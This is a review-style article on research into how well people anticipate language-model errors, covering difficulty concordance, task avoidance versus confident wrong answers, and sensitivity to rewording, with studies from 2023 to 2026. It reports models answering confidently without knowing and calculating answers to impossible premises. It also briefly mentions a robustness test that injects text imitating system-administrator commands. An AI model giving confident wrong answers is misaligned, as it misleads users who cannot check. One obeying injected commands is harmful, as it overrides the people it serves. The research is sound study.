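
A better model can score lower even if its users' beliefs are right on average. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and its users give every answer a 95% chance of being right, while another is right half the time and its users give every answer a 50% chance. At the 50% threshold, the better model scores about 0.9 and the weaker one 0.5. At the 99% threshold, the better model scores 0.19 and the weaker one still scores 0.5. The better model scores lower there because its users, though not overconfident,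 trust it more and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that people overrate GPT-4, though it fits the idea that they are less prepared for the errors of a model they trust more.

Vafa and colleagues also simulated the beliefs in this part of the study. Survey respondents did not judge GPT-4 by name or compare it with Alpaca. BERT estimated how likely a person's belief was to change, given a pair of questions and whether the model had got the first one right. Vafa and colleagues then used that estimate to adjust the prior belief, drawing on the average beliefs respondents had reported after right and wrong answers. GPT-4 presumably gets more first questions right, so the simulated people would tend to trust it more on the second question, including when it gets that one wrong.

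The differences at 99% are also small. The best and worst of the eight scores are 0.013 apart, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs and have no error bars. If GPT-4 got 125 of those pairs wrong and the simulated beliefs about them had a standard deviation of 0.1, chance alone would give its score a standard error of about 0.009. But the larger models generally scored lower than the smaller ones at this threshold, which would be a coincidence if the differences were only noise. Vafa and colleagues got a similar reversal with a second scoring method, although GPT-4 was still the best model at the 95% threshold under that method. The second method also penalizes a trusted model heavily for its few errors, so it doesn't settle whether the differences at 99% are noise.

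### Failures that people did not expect

A pair of questions from the survey shows how a sensible guess can go wrong. The first puts Alice, Bob and Claire on the same soccer team, with Alice at fullback, Bob as cheerleader and Claire at left winger. They swap positions several times, and the model has to work out where Claire ends up. Llama-2 70B got this right. The second question has the same three people, but Alice starts as right winger and Claire as striker, and the model has to say where Alice ends up. Respondents who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second question, but it got that one wrong.

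The second question has different positions and a different answer, so it does not quite preserve the meaning of the first. But a person who could solve the first could almost certainly solve the second. With three positions to choose from, the model could also have got the first right by luck. If so, it had no real skill at tracking swaps, and the respondents mistook a guess for an ability. That would be just as much of a problem for users, because they see only the answer.

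In another case, the same model correctly worked out how much of any extra income people would spend, then failed a string of additions and multiplications. In a third, it correctly said that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy, but then couldn't tell which of two scenarios described something clearly wrong. Vafa and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

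A smaller experiment in the same paper compared models with people on high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents saw an answer to one question and predicted whether the same source would get another right. They knew that some answers came from AI systems and some from people, but not which. Vafa and colleagues then checked the predictions for 585 pairs of questions against the actual results. When respondents were confident that an answer would be right or that it would be wrong, they were correct more often if the answer came from a person.

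This experiment comes close to the fair comparison that Schneier and Sanders's essay lacked, although it didn't include rewordings. It also uses beliefs that people reported. But it covers only two tasks, and the human answers came from 15 people. Respondents didn't know which answers came from a model, so they couldn't adjust their guesses. The experiment therefore shows that people's usual way of generalizing works better for predicting people than for predicting models, but not how well people can predict a model when they know it is one.

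### What people assume about difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that these guesses go wrong because people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, an assumption the paper calls *human projection*. They gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for the people who took the same test. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

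Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on individual problems. The average prediction was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, when its performance didn't differ between them. They therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from an error that looks strange to them. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot. They paired conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, one of them more unreasonable. For example, if a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install the seat nor a recommendation for baby food would help, but the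 baby food would seem much stranger. The drop in people's belief in the chatbot was 80% larger after the stranger mistakes. Only 39% of the parents who saw those mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so some of those who turned away from it probably lost a good source of advice.

### Whether experience helps

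Vafa and colleagues measured beliefs after a single answer and acknowledge that people may generalize differently after several. Rambachan told MIT that people may get better at generalizing just by using language models more.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants longer experience, with 60 rounds of feedback. In each round, participants gave a maths problem to either a randomly chosen person or an AI, and saw whether the answer was right. The AI got 66% right on both grade-school and high-school problems, while people got 78% right on the grade-school problems but only 23% on the high-school ones. The best choice was therefore to give grade-school problems to people and high-school problems to the AI. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each type.

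When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants gave it both types of problem, compared with 15% when the experiment described it as a "black box". More participants made the best choice with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%). Each group had just under 60 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave the AI both types, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of improvement to participants misjudging which problems people find hard, since that version didn't label the problems by school level.

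The sixty rounds gave participants little evidence about the easy problems. Someone who split the 30 easy problems equally between the people and the AI would expect about 12 right answers from the people and 10 from the AI, a difference that chance could easily hide. Giving every problem to the AI also lowered the score by only about one right answer in the final 20. So the participants' mistakes don't prove that they were unable to learn. The difference between Morgan and the black box is better evidence that the presentation of an AI affects how people generalize about it.

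*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. This is consistent with the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success on one prediction task often doesn't carry over to another, even within the same data set. For example, a model might predict well which people in a survey have jobs but predict badly which of them own homes. Even a fairly careful user, who tests a model on one task before trusting it with the whole subject, could therefore misjudge it.

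No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the survey by Vafa and colleagues with newer models or followed users over months to see whether their predictions improve. The newest model in the original study was GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. Newer models may fail less often on questions that look easy, but users may also trust them more, and it is unclear from the survey which effect is larger.

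## Errors on easy questions: 32 language models and 15 ways of asking

People tend to expect a model to fail where a person would fail. Zhou and colleagues tested this expectation on 32 language models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open family from the research group BigScience. Some are *raw* models, trained only to continue a text, and the others are *shaped-up* models, which their developers trained further to follow instructions, often with feedback from people. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models exist in both forms, so Zhou and colleagues could separate the effect of this extra training from the effect of size.

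The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer multiple-choice science questions ranging from basic facts to graduate-level problems, and transform text, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Zhou and colleagues asked each of the about 9,300 questions in 15 natural wordings, taken from or modelled on ones in textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. This gave them about 4.2 million answers, far too many to mark by hand, so they wrote simple rules to mark them automatically.

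### A human scale of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues needed a single scale of difficulty to compare sums with anagrams. For each set of questions, they used a survey to choose a measurable feature that tracks how hard people expect a question to be. They chose the number of carries for sums, the number of letters for anagrams, how little known the city is for geography, and a mixture of length and the amount of editing for text transformation. The science questions already had human ratings. Zhou and colleagues then converted each feature to a score from 0 to 100, which represents people's estimate of the chance that an average person would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" ("quoting") scores 50, and adding 47309068053 and 95464 scores 65.

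A scale of expected difficulty is appropriate because users decide what to hand over to a model by how hard it looks. But "easy" means different things in different sets. A geography question about Toronto, a well-known city, scores 92 for difficulty. Even the easier geography questions are therefore probably ones that most people would expect to get wrong, so a model's failure on them would surprise fewer users than a failure on "efe".

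Most tests mark answers as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues added a third category, *avoidant*, for responses that don't answer the question, such as refusals, hedging and off-topic text, and they call this behaviour *task avoidance*. Users can see that an avoidant response hasn't answered the question, but they may copy a plausible wrong answer into a spreadsheet without noticing the error.

### Mistakes at the easy end

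Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high for every model family and every set of questions except BLOOM on addition. Human expectations are therefore a good guide to accuracy on average, but the models still made errors on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

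Zhou and colleagues measure this with *difficulty concordance*, which is high when a model comes close to getting every question right up to some level of difficulty and every harder question wrong. Suppose two models each get half of a test right. One answers the easier half correctly and fails on the rest. The other's accuracy falls steadily, from 70% on the easiest questions to 30% on the hardest. Difficulty predicts the accuracy of both, but only the first model has a range of questions on which users can stop checking its answers.

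Shaped-up models were right more often than raw ones but had lower concordance. The lower concordance is a limited criticism, because it measures how easily a user could learn where a model will fail, not how much the model can do. A model that could only add single digits would have perfect concordance.

The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect from the easiest up to medium difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the latest models of all three families secured no reliable operating area. Yael Moros-Daval, one of the researchers, makes a stricter statement in Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*: there is no "safe zone" in which models "can be trusted to work perfectly". But hardly anything works perfectly, including people. On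 easier science questions, GPT-4 would comfortably pass the 80% threshold of the defect-inspection game, though it might not be good enough for a drug dose.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused the pattern by focusing on difficult questions. Training data increasingly include difficult examples, and a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by getting it to answer more hard questions correctly, even if it still misses some easy ones. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

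### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Avoidance fell drastically between GPT-3 ada, the smallest and oldest of the GPT models, and text-davinci-003 from 2022, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

A model can get better and riskier at once. In a hypothetical example, an older model gets 40 questions in 100 right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 70 right, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The newer model is much more useful, but it gives more wrong answers. Counting both wrong answers and avoided questions as failures, wrong answers make up 93% of its failures, compared with 33% for the older model. Zhou and colleagues call this tendency to answer without knowing *ultracrepidarianism*, and they found that it grew with scale.

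Much of the older models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it doesn't show that they were cautious. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they more often said they didn't know, which is an improvement, but they did so too rarely to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Landymore, in *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds*, covered the study as evidence of lying. The study counted wrong answers and provides no evidence about whether the models intended to deceive.

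A model that avoided questions sensibly would do so more often as they got harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs of this, for instance in the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. As difficulty rose, the share of wrong answers usually grew faster than the share of non-answers. So users had no range of hard questions that these models would reliably decline, and almost no range of easy ones that they would reliably get right. Landymore reports that José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, proposed a threshold of difficulty above which a chatbot would say "no, I don't know". The weak link between avoidance and difficulty suggests that developers would have to train models deliberately to do this.

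### Fifteen wordings of the same question

*Prompting stability* measures how likely an answer is to stay in the same category when the wording changes. A model might get one sum right in 12 of the 15 wordings and another in 3. If someone picks one of its right answers at random and asks the same sum again in a randomly chosen wording, the answer will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A wrong answer also has a 68% chance of staying wrong. Zhou and colleagues average the two figures and rescale the result so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 100, which gives this model a stability of 36. A model that got the first sum right in every wording and the second in none would have the same average accuracy, 50%, but a stability of 100.

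Raw GPT models and the LLaMA models were highly sensitive to wording, even on addition, where the request leaves little room for misunderstanding. Some raw models could answer easy questions correctly only with a few well-chosen wordings. The shaped-up models were more stable, most clearly in the GPT series, but wording still affected some of their results across the range of difficulty. All the models ran at a setting that removes deliberate randomness, so the differences came from the wording. Ordinary chatbots usually have some randomness, so they can give different answers to the same request.

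Changing "Add 3913 and 92" to "3913 + 92 =" can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but some wordings that did better than others on hard questions did worse on easy ones. A user who tests wordings on difficult sums and keeps the one that works could therefore get more wrong answers on the simple sums that make up most of their work.

The 15 wordings count equally in these averages. Zhou and colleagues had no data on how often people use each one, so the results don't show how much instability a typical user would see. If nearly everyone writes "3913 + 92 =", a failure on the "Add" wording does little harm. Later studies have repeated the rewording test on models from 2025 and 2026.

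### When people check the answers

Errors matter less if people catch them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to mark a wrong answer as correct.

Zhou and colleagues found a safe operating region only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Answers to both are easy to check. Redoing a 60-digit sum takes patience, and someone who doesn't know the cities around Toronto can't judge an answer about them. According to Landymore, participants misjudged 10% to 40% of the answers.

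People didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, although they could tell which questions were hard. Giving them an "unsure" option didn't solve the problem. This is surprising because people in the experiments on human projection relied too heavily on difficulty when they predicted a model's performance. One possible reason for the difference is that a person making a prediction sees only the question, whereas a person checking an answer sees a fluent, finished response.

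Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that most participants were not experts. A chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. But much of the appeal of a general model is that it answers questions outside the user's expertise, and these participants are about the right sample for studying that use.

### Models that reason before they answer

*Nature* received the paper in June 2023 and published it in September 2024. By then OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they left out models with sophisticated reasoning and models that use other tools, such as a calculator. A model with a calculator should get 3913 + 92 right however the question is worded, as long as it uses the calculator.

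Outside researchers pointed to the delay. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid reported that he had tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview and seen a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected to the choice of tasks. He argued that anagrams, sums and city geography are particularly hard for language models, and he doubted that many people use the models for them. That objection is somewhat fair for the anagrams but less so for the text transformations, which Zhou and colleagues designed to resemble real office work.

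To address newer models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. The model o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In another example, o1-mini spent 103 seconds on a very hard question and then gave a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. In other cases, a new wording turned a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues call the examples anecdotal. These show that such failures still happened in 2024, but not how often, because the researchers picked them to make the point.

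### Easy questions in 2025 and 2026

Some apparent failures on easy questions come from mistakes in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed or corrected the faulty questions in 15 older tests that models had nearly mastered. On most of these tests, faults in the questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the apparent errors. Even so, on most of the corrected tests, no model answered every question correctly. One question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink" and asks what "it" refers to. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, got this wrong.

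Vendrow and colleagues also found a more regular failure. On certain questions that asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Users would not guess this in advance, but the pattern is simple, and someone who had read about it could avoid the problem.

Models can also fail on easy questions that look like famous hard ones. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they plainly can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn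 maroon. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the original puzzles and 63% of the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the trivial versions.

The wrong answers often repeated the solution to the original puzzle. When the researchers retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, with football fans in place of chameleons, every model did better: Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The logic hadn't changed, so part of the failure came from the wording. On those 64 puzzles, however, o3 did about as well on the trivial versions as on the originals (75% and 73%), so models don't always do worse on the trivial version. Few people will give a model an altered puzzle, but a lawyer or a doctor may well have a case that differs from the textbook one in a single detail.

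Malek and colleagues also gave models tasks that are simple but tedious, and the errors on these followed a clearer pattern. On one logic task with four options, OpenAI's o1 was almost always right about short formulas, but it was right only 73% to 80% of the time about longer ones and 35% to 43% of the time about the longest. A user could learn to distrust the model on long formulas.

Failures on spelling tasks are harder to foresee. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. The words that were difficult for people partly overlapped with those that were difficult for models. But models missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, even though people found these words easy and they are clearly in the models' vocabulary.

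The best recent test of difficulty concordance uses Dutch word puzzles. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) asked for one word that fits three clues, such as *advocaat* for a football coach, an egg liqueur and a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 puzzles, so the number who solved it directly measures its difficulty. The table shows the percentage that two OpenAI models got right.

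| Speakers who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026, maximum reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Errors on the easiest puzzles fell from 21.1% to 4.7%, a drop of more than three-quarters, while errors on the hardest fell by 60%. This differs from the older pattern, in which models improved mainly on hard questions. Much of the change comes from reasoning, as GPT-5.6 Sol still missed 12.6% of the easiest puzzles with reasoning switched off. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find difficult might shrink over time. Universitat Politècnica de València cited the 2024 study as proof that it hadn't, but these results support his prediction.

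Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer about once in 21 attempts at puzzles that everyone had solved. Its accuracy differed by just 5 points between the puzzles that all three speakers solved and those that only one did. The model is weakest on the puzzles that people find hardest, but over most of the range, human difficulty gives a user little help in deciding which answers to check.

Avoidance was still rare. The best of the speakers who attempted all 200 puzzles failed on 78 and left 47 of those blank. In the comparable run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 25 and left 7 blank because it used up its allowance of text while still searching. The prompt asked only for the word, which gave the model little encouragement to decline. Even so, someone given both sets of answers could identify most of the speaker's failures from the blanks, but not most of the model's.

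Some visual problems that are easy for people are still very hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 visual problems, such as following a rope through its tangles or counting the patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The researchers built the test around a suspected weakness, so it doesn't represent ordinary use of images, and it has only five problems of each type.

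Total failure may be among the easier weaknesses for users to handle. GPT-5.5 failed every problem in 11 of the 17 types, and someone who tries it on a few tangled ropes will soon stop asking it about them. Zhang and colleagues also tested coding agents, which write and run their own programs to analyse the image. These were far more capable, solving between 24.7% and 50.6% of the problems, but they often failed to detect when their own programs had gone wrong. A user who gets a right answer half the time has more reason to keep asking.

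## Changes of wording in current models

Small changes to a prompt (the text a user gives a model) used to have very large effects. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's format could shift accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points, according to Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, looked for the properties that make a prompt's wording work. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, varying the grammar or vocabulary one step at a time, and tested them on five models of up to 30 billion parameters. For example, they changed "Do you find this movie review positive?" to "Might you find this movie review positive?", or replaced "movie review" with "movie appraisal". Changing "must" to "might" lowered one model's accuracy by 17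 points. Another model judged one set of film reviews most accurately, at 97.6%, with the odd prompt "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie", but the same prompt did barely better than chance on another set.

Leidinger and colleagues then checked whether accuracy depended on a prompt's length, on how common or ambiguous its words were, or on its *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. None of these reliably predicted which prompts would work. On one task, higher perplexity went with higher accuracy in one model (correlation 0.46) and lower accuracy in another (−0.59). A user who expected the second model to follow the first model's pattern would have been wrong.

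### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Some of this instability came from how the answers were scored. Leidinger and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to answers such as "yes" and "no", rather than having it write a reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that methods like this exaggerate prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates when scored by probabilities, but only half a point when another language model judged the meaning of its written answers. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a fault of the tests than of the models.

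That holds for averages, but Hua and colleagues' data are less reassuring about single questions. To check the automatic judge, they had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time, and on the other 27% at least one template changed the result. The share of questions with a constant result ranged from 88% on short factual questions to 52% on graduate-level science. Hua and colleagues treat 73% as high agreement, which is reasonable for ranking models but would probably seem less so to a user with one question to ask. The answers came from two small models, Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, so the share of questions where wording changes the result may be lower for stronger models.

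Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found the same thing with politeness. They asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times each with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's overall accuracy was about the same with both openings. But on one question it was right 61 percentage points more often with one opening, and on another it was right 63 points more often with the other. Accuracy shifted by 22 points or more on at least 20 of the questions, about a tenth of the total. The paper lists only the largest shifts, but fewer than one that significant would be expected by chance among 198 questions.

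GPT-4o also gave different answers to the same prompt. With the standard prompt, it was right in most of the 100 attempts on about 47% of the questions, but right in all 100 on only about 30%. Someone who rewords a question and gets a different answer can't tell from one try whether the new wording caused the change.

### Ten versions of one instruction

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on instructions that a program can check, such as writing a certain number of words or avoiding commas. They had a language model write nine variants of each of 541 requests from an existing test, then removed faulty variants with another automatic check.

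One of the original requests is for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Three variants of each request only rephrase it, for example by asking for a "blog-style article" of the same length. Three add a requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the task or its numbers, for example to "around 450 words". Only the rephrasings preserve the original meaning, though a user might expect a model that can handle one version to handle them all.

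Dong and colleagues measure *reliable@10*, the share of requests for which a model gets the original and all nine variants right. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original requests but had a reliable@10 of 78.4%. Much of that drop comes from variants that changed the task. Counting only the originals and their three rephrasings, GPT-5 got all four versions right for 90.4% of the requests. So for 5.5% of the requests, or about 30, it followed the original but failed at least one rephrasing.

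This is a big improvement on older models. The late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo followed 61.6% of the original requests, but followed all four versions of only 48.4%. So it failed at least one rephrasing of more than a fifth of the requests it had originally followed, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.

A drop from accuracy to reliable@10 is hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop to expect. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 96.0% and a reliable@10 of 88.0%. If each version of a request independently had a 96% chance of success, all ten would succeed 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time. If all ten versions always succeeded or failed together, reliable@10 would be 96%. The actual figure lies between the two, so failures cluster on certain requests but don't always affect every version. The table gives the same calculation for two other kinds of instruction and a second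 model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

| Instruction | Model | Accuracy | Reliable@10 if failures were independent | Actual reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | GPT-5 | 96.0% | 66% | 88.0% |
| Word count | Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 16% | 40.0% |
| All capital letters | GPT-5 | 80.4% | 11% | 44.0% |
| All capital letters | Qwen3-32B | 69.2% | 3% | 12.0% |
| Include a title | GPT-5 | 99.5% | 95% | 97.3% |
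| Include a title | Qwen3-32B | 98.4% | 85% | 89.2% |

Clustering determines how much a user can learn from one failure. Suppose GPT-5's 96% on word counts is its average over all ten versions. Then 4% of its answers are wrong, all of them within the 12% of requests where at least one version fails. On average, a third of the versions of those requests fail. After seeing one version fail, a user should expect another version of the same request to fail at least 26% of the time, instead of 4%. A success only lowers the expected failure rate from 4% to about 3%. Users see far more successes than failures, so they learn little from most of their experience about where the model is weak.

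The kind of instruction is a better guide to where a model will fail. GPT-5 nearly always includes a title when asked, but when asked for capital letters, it got all ten versions of a request right less than half the time. A user could learn to check for stray lower-case letters, which is easy. Failures within one kind of instruction are harder to predict. In a trial with the smaller Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues changed only the word limit, and raising it from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many requests fail.

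Some of these failures come from randomness in the models' output rather than from the variants. Dong and colleagues also gave four models the original request ten times, with the usual randomness switched on. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had an accuracy of 92.1%, got all ten repetitions right for 85.6% of the requests and all ten variants right for 71.0%. Across the four models, the drop from repetition alone was between about a third and three-fifths as large as the drop from the variants. Users who blame their phrasing for a failure will often be wrong, and may form false beliefs about which words work.

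### Reworded maths problems

Golsefid's results, from August 2026, are much more favourable to the models. She changed 100 grade-school maths problems in seven ways, each at five levels of severity. Six kinds of change leave the correct answer the same: rewording, misspelling, reformatting, adding irrelevant sentences, adding background, and adding instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the model should say that it is. After automatic checks, 4,473 altered problems remained. Four models answered them, and the strongest was OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025.

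Golsefid scores each kind of change by the share of correct answers, giving more weight to problems whose text changed more. The model o4-mini solved 98.0% of the original problems and scored 96.5% on the reworded ones, 98.9% on the misspelled ones and 98.5% on the reformatted ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy changed about as little. No model fell below 80% of its original accuracy at any level of rewording or reformatting. But misspellings lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Microsoft's phi4-mini, from 72% to 47%.

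All four models fell below 80% when the added instructions conflicted with the task. The two strongest models did so only at the highest level, where the added text imitates commands from a system administrator. Such text is closer to an attack than to anything an ordinary user would write by accident.

Impossible premises are more relevant to ordinary use. All four models noticed missing information more than 90% of the time, but three of them noticed an impossible premise only 7% or 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway. Phi4-mini, the weakest at the original problems, noticed one 47% of the time. Knowing about this weakness may not help users much, because someone who puts an impossible premise into a question usually hasn't noticed that it's impossible.

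Irrelevant material is easier to look out for. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) tested models on simple maths problems after filling up to 90% of their input limit with web pages, financial statements and news articles. GPT-4o solved 62.5% fewer problems than without the extra text, while the reasoning model o1-preview solved only 3.6% fewer. The drop depended little on how many steps a problem needed, so users couldn't have predicted its size from the difficulty of the question. But users can see when they have pasted in a hundred pages, and can remove some of them.

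### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Golsefid reports averages, whereas reliable@10 counts a request as a failure if any version of it fails. An average of 96.5% on reworded problems suggests stability, as would GPT-5's 96.0% on word counts if Dong and colleagues had reported only that. But Golsefid's published averages don't show whether the failures are spread across many problems or concentrated on a few. The test has 573 reworded problems, nearly six per original. If o4-mini failed 3.5% of them independently, it would get every rewording right for only about 82% of the originals. If the failures all fell on the same problems, the figure would be 96.5%.

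Two-thirds of the variants written for reliable@10 change what the user asks for, so the fairest comparison is between Golsefid's rewordings and the variants that only rephrase the request. GPT-5 lost 5.5 points on those rephrasings. In Golsefid's tests, o4-mini lost an average of 1.5 points from rewording, or about nine extra failures in 573. Both losses are small, and the larger one comes from the stricter measure.

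The tasks probably also explain some of the difference. A maths problem has one number as its answer, and a model that works through it correctly can recover from an awkward phrase. An instruction to use only capital letters applies to every word of the reply, so one lowercase letter counts as a failure. A better test would give the same models the same questions, using only rewordings that keep the meaning. It would report both the average score and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. It would also run each wording many times to separate the effect of wording from chance.

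Models' answers seem to be less stable when the question has no clear answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models to judge the ordinary meaning of words in 138 legal scenarios, and varied how it phrased the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible verdicts at least once. There appear to have been nine versions of each question, in which case tossing a coin would have produced the same verdict throughout in about eight combinations, close to the nine observed. But the changes in verdict may not be random, because some versions reversed the order of the answers or added a negation. A model that simply favoured "yes" would contradict itself on the negated version every time, and a lawyer could learn to allow for that pattern.

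### Models of late 2026

The latest evidence comes from side checks in studies of other subjects. *AlienBench* (November 2026) measures the novelty of creatures imagined by models. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged between 3.20 and 5.40 on its scale, depending on which of six hand-written prompts it received. The researchers chose wordings that don't explicitly ask for something strange. Still, different words for the creature or the planet may reasonably suggest different things to a writer, so the variation isn't clearly a fault.

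*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) asked models what they would protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Rewording 262 of these questions caused no statistically reliable shift in the overall choices of four models. As with politeness and GPT-4o, many individual choices could still have changed in opposite directions without shifting the total.

A short search found no dedicated test of how late-2026 models handle rewordings of questions that have right answers. GPT-5 failed fewer rewordings than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that the newest models fail even fewer, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

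### Telling in advance which wording will fail

Researchers have mostly tested whether software can predict which requests will fail. Dong and colleagues tried three methods on two small Qwen models, using only the request. They scored each method by AUC, a ranking measure on which guessing gets 50%. Asking the model for its confidence scored 55% on one model and 52% on the other, and perplexity scored 50% and 53%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 76% on both, but ordinary users cannot see that activity.

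*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which two language models wrote nine variations of each of 11,469 trivia and general-knowledge questions. When asked in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, one model correctly answered Khartoum. When asked at which "geographical location" they meet, it replied "Sudan's confluence". The second question is vaguer, and the reply isn't exactly false, so some of these variations don't fully preserve the original meaning.

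The task was to predict whether a model would answer each version correctly. On the harder set of questions, Llama 3.1 predicted success nearly every time, but only about 11% of its confident predictions of success were right. The most accurate method on that set was right 71% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, since models failed about 89% of the versions, but it would be useless for finding the versions that work. On the easier set, the best method was right 66% of the time, compared with 52% to 55% for always predicting failure.

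Even these modest scores may overstate how well software can judge wording. Both studies mixed many different requests together, so a method could score well by recognizing hard questions, even if it couldn't predict which wording of a question would work badly. Users who have already decided what to ask need that prediction about wording.

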